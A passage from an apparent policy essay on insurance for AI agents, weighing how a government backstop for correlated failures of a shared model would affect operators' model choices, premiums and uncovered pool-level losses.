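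The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

That reply overlooks how a backstop could change operators' choices before any disaster. Under the charges for the worst years described earlier, a member that switched from the common model to an independent one saved about $3,000 a year. If the government covered the common shock for free, users of either model would need about the same collateral, and that saving would disappear. More members might then choose the common model, making the shock larger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports evidence of a similar problem with the US terrorism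 program, which it describes as a straight subsidy.

A government could preserve some of the incentive to switch models by charging for its promise. It could start with a premium of $300 a year, the average annual cost of the common shock for each exposed member. That wouldn't persuade a member to switch if the other model caused $500 a year in extra mistakes. If exposed members remained responsible for a fifth of the shock, switching would save each of them about $600 a year in collateral, which would be enough. Price-Anderson combines both approaches, since plant owners pay for the first layer and remain liable for calls in the second.

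A federal backstop would also leave many pools' worst events uncovered. If a software package used only by accounting agents failed, the resulting claims could empty a pool of accounting firms at $60m, far below a national threshold of $500m or more. Members would still need to hold the money, find a private reinsurer, or tell their customers in advance how little they would receive.
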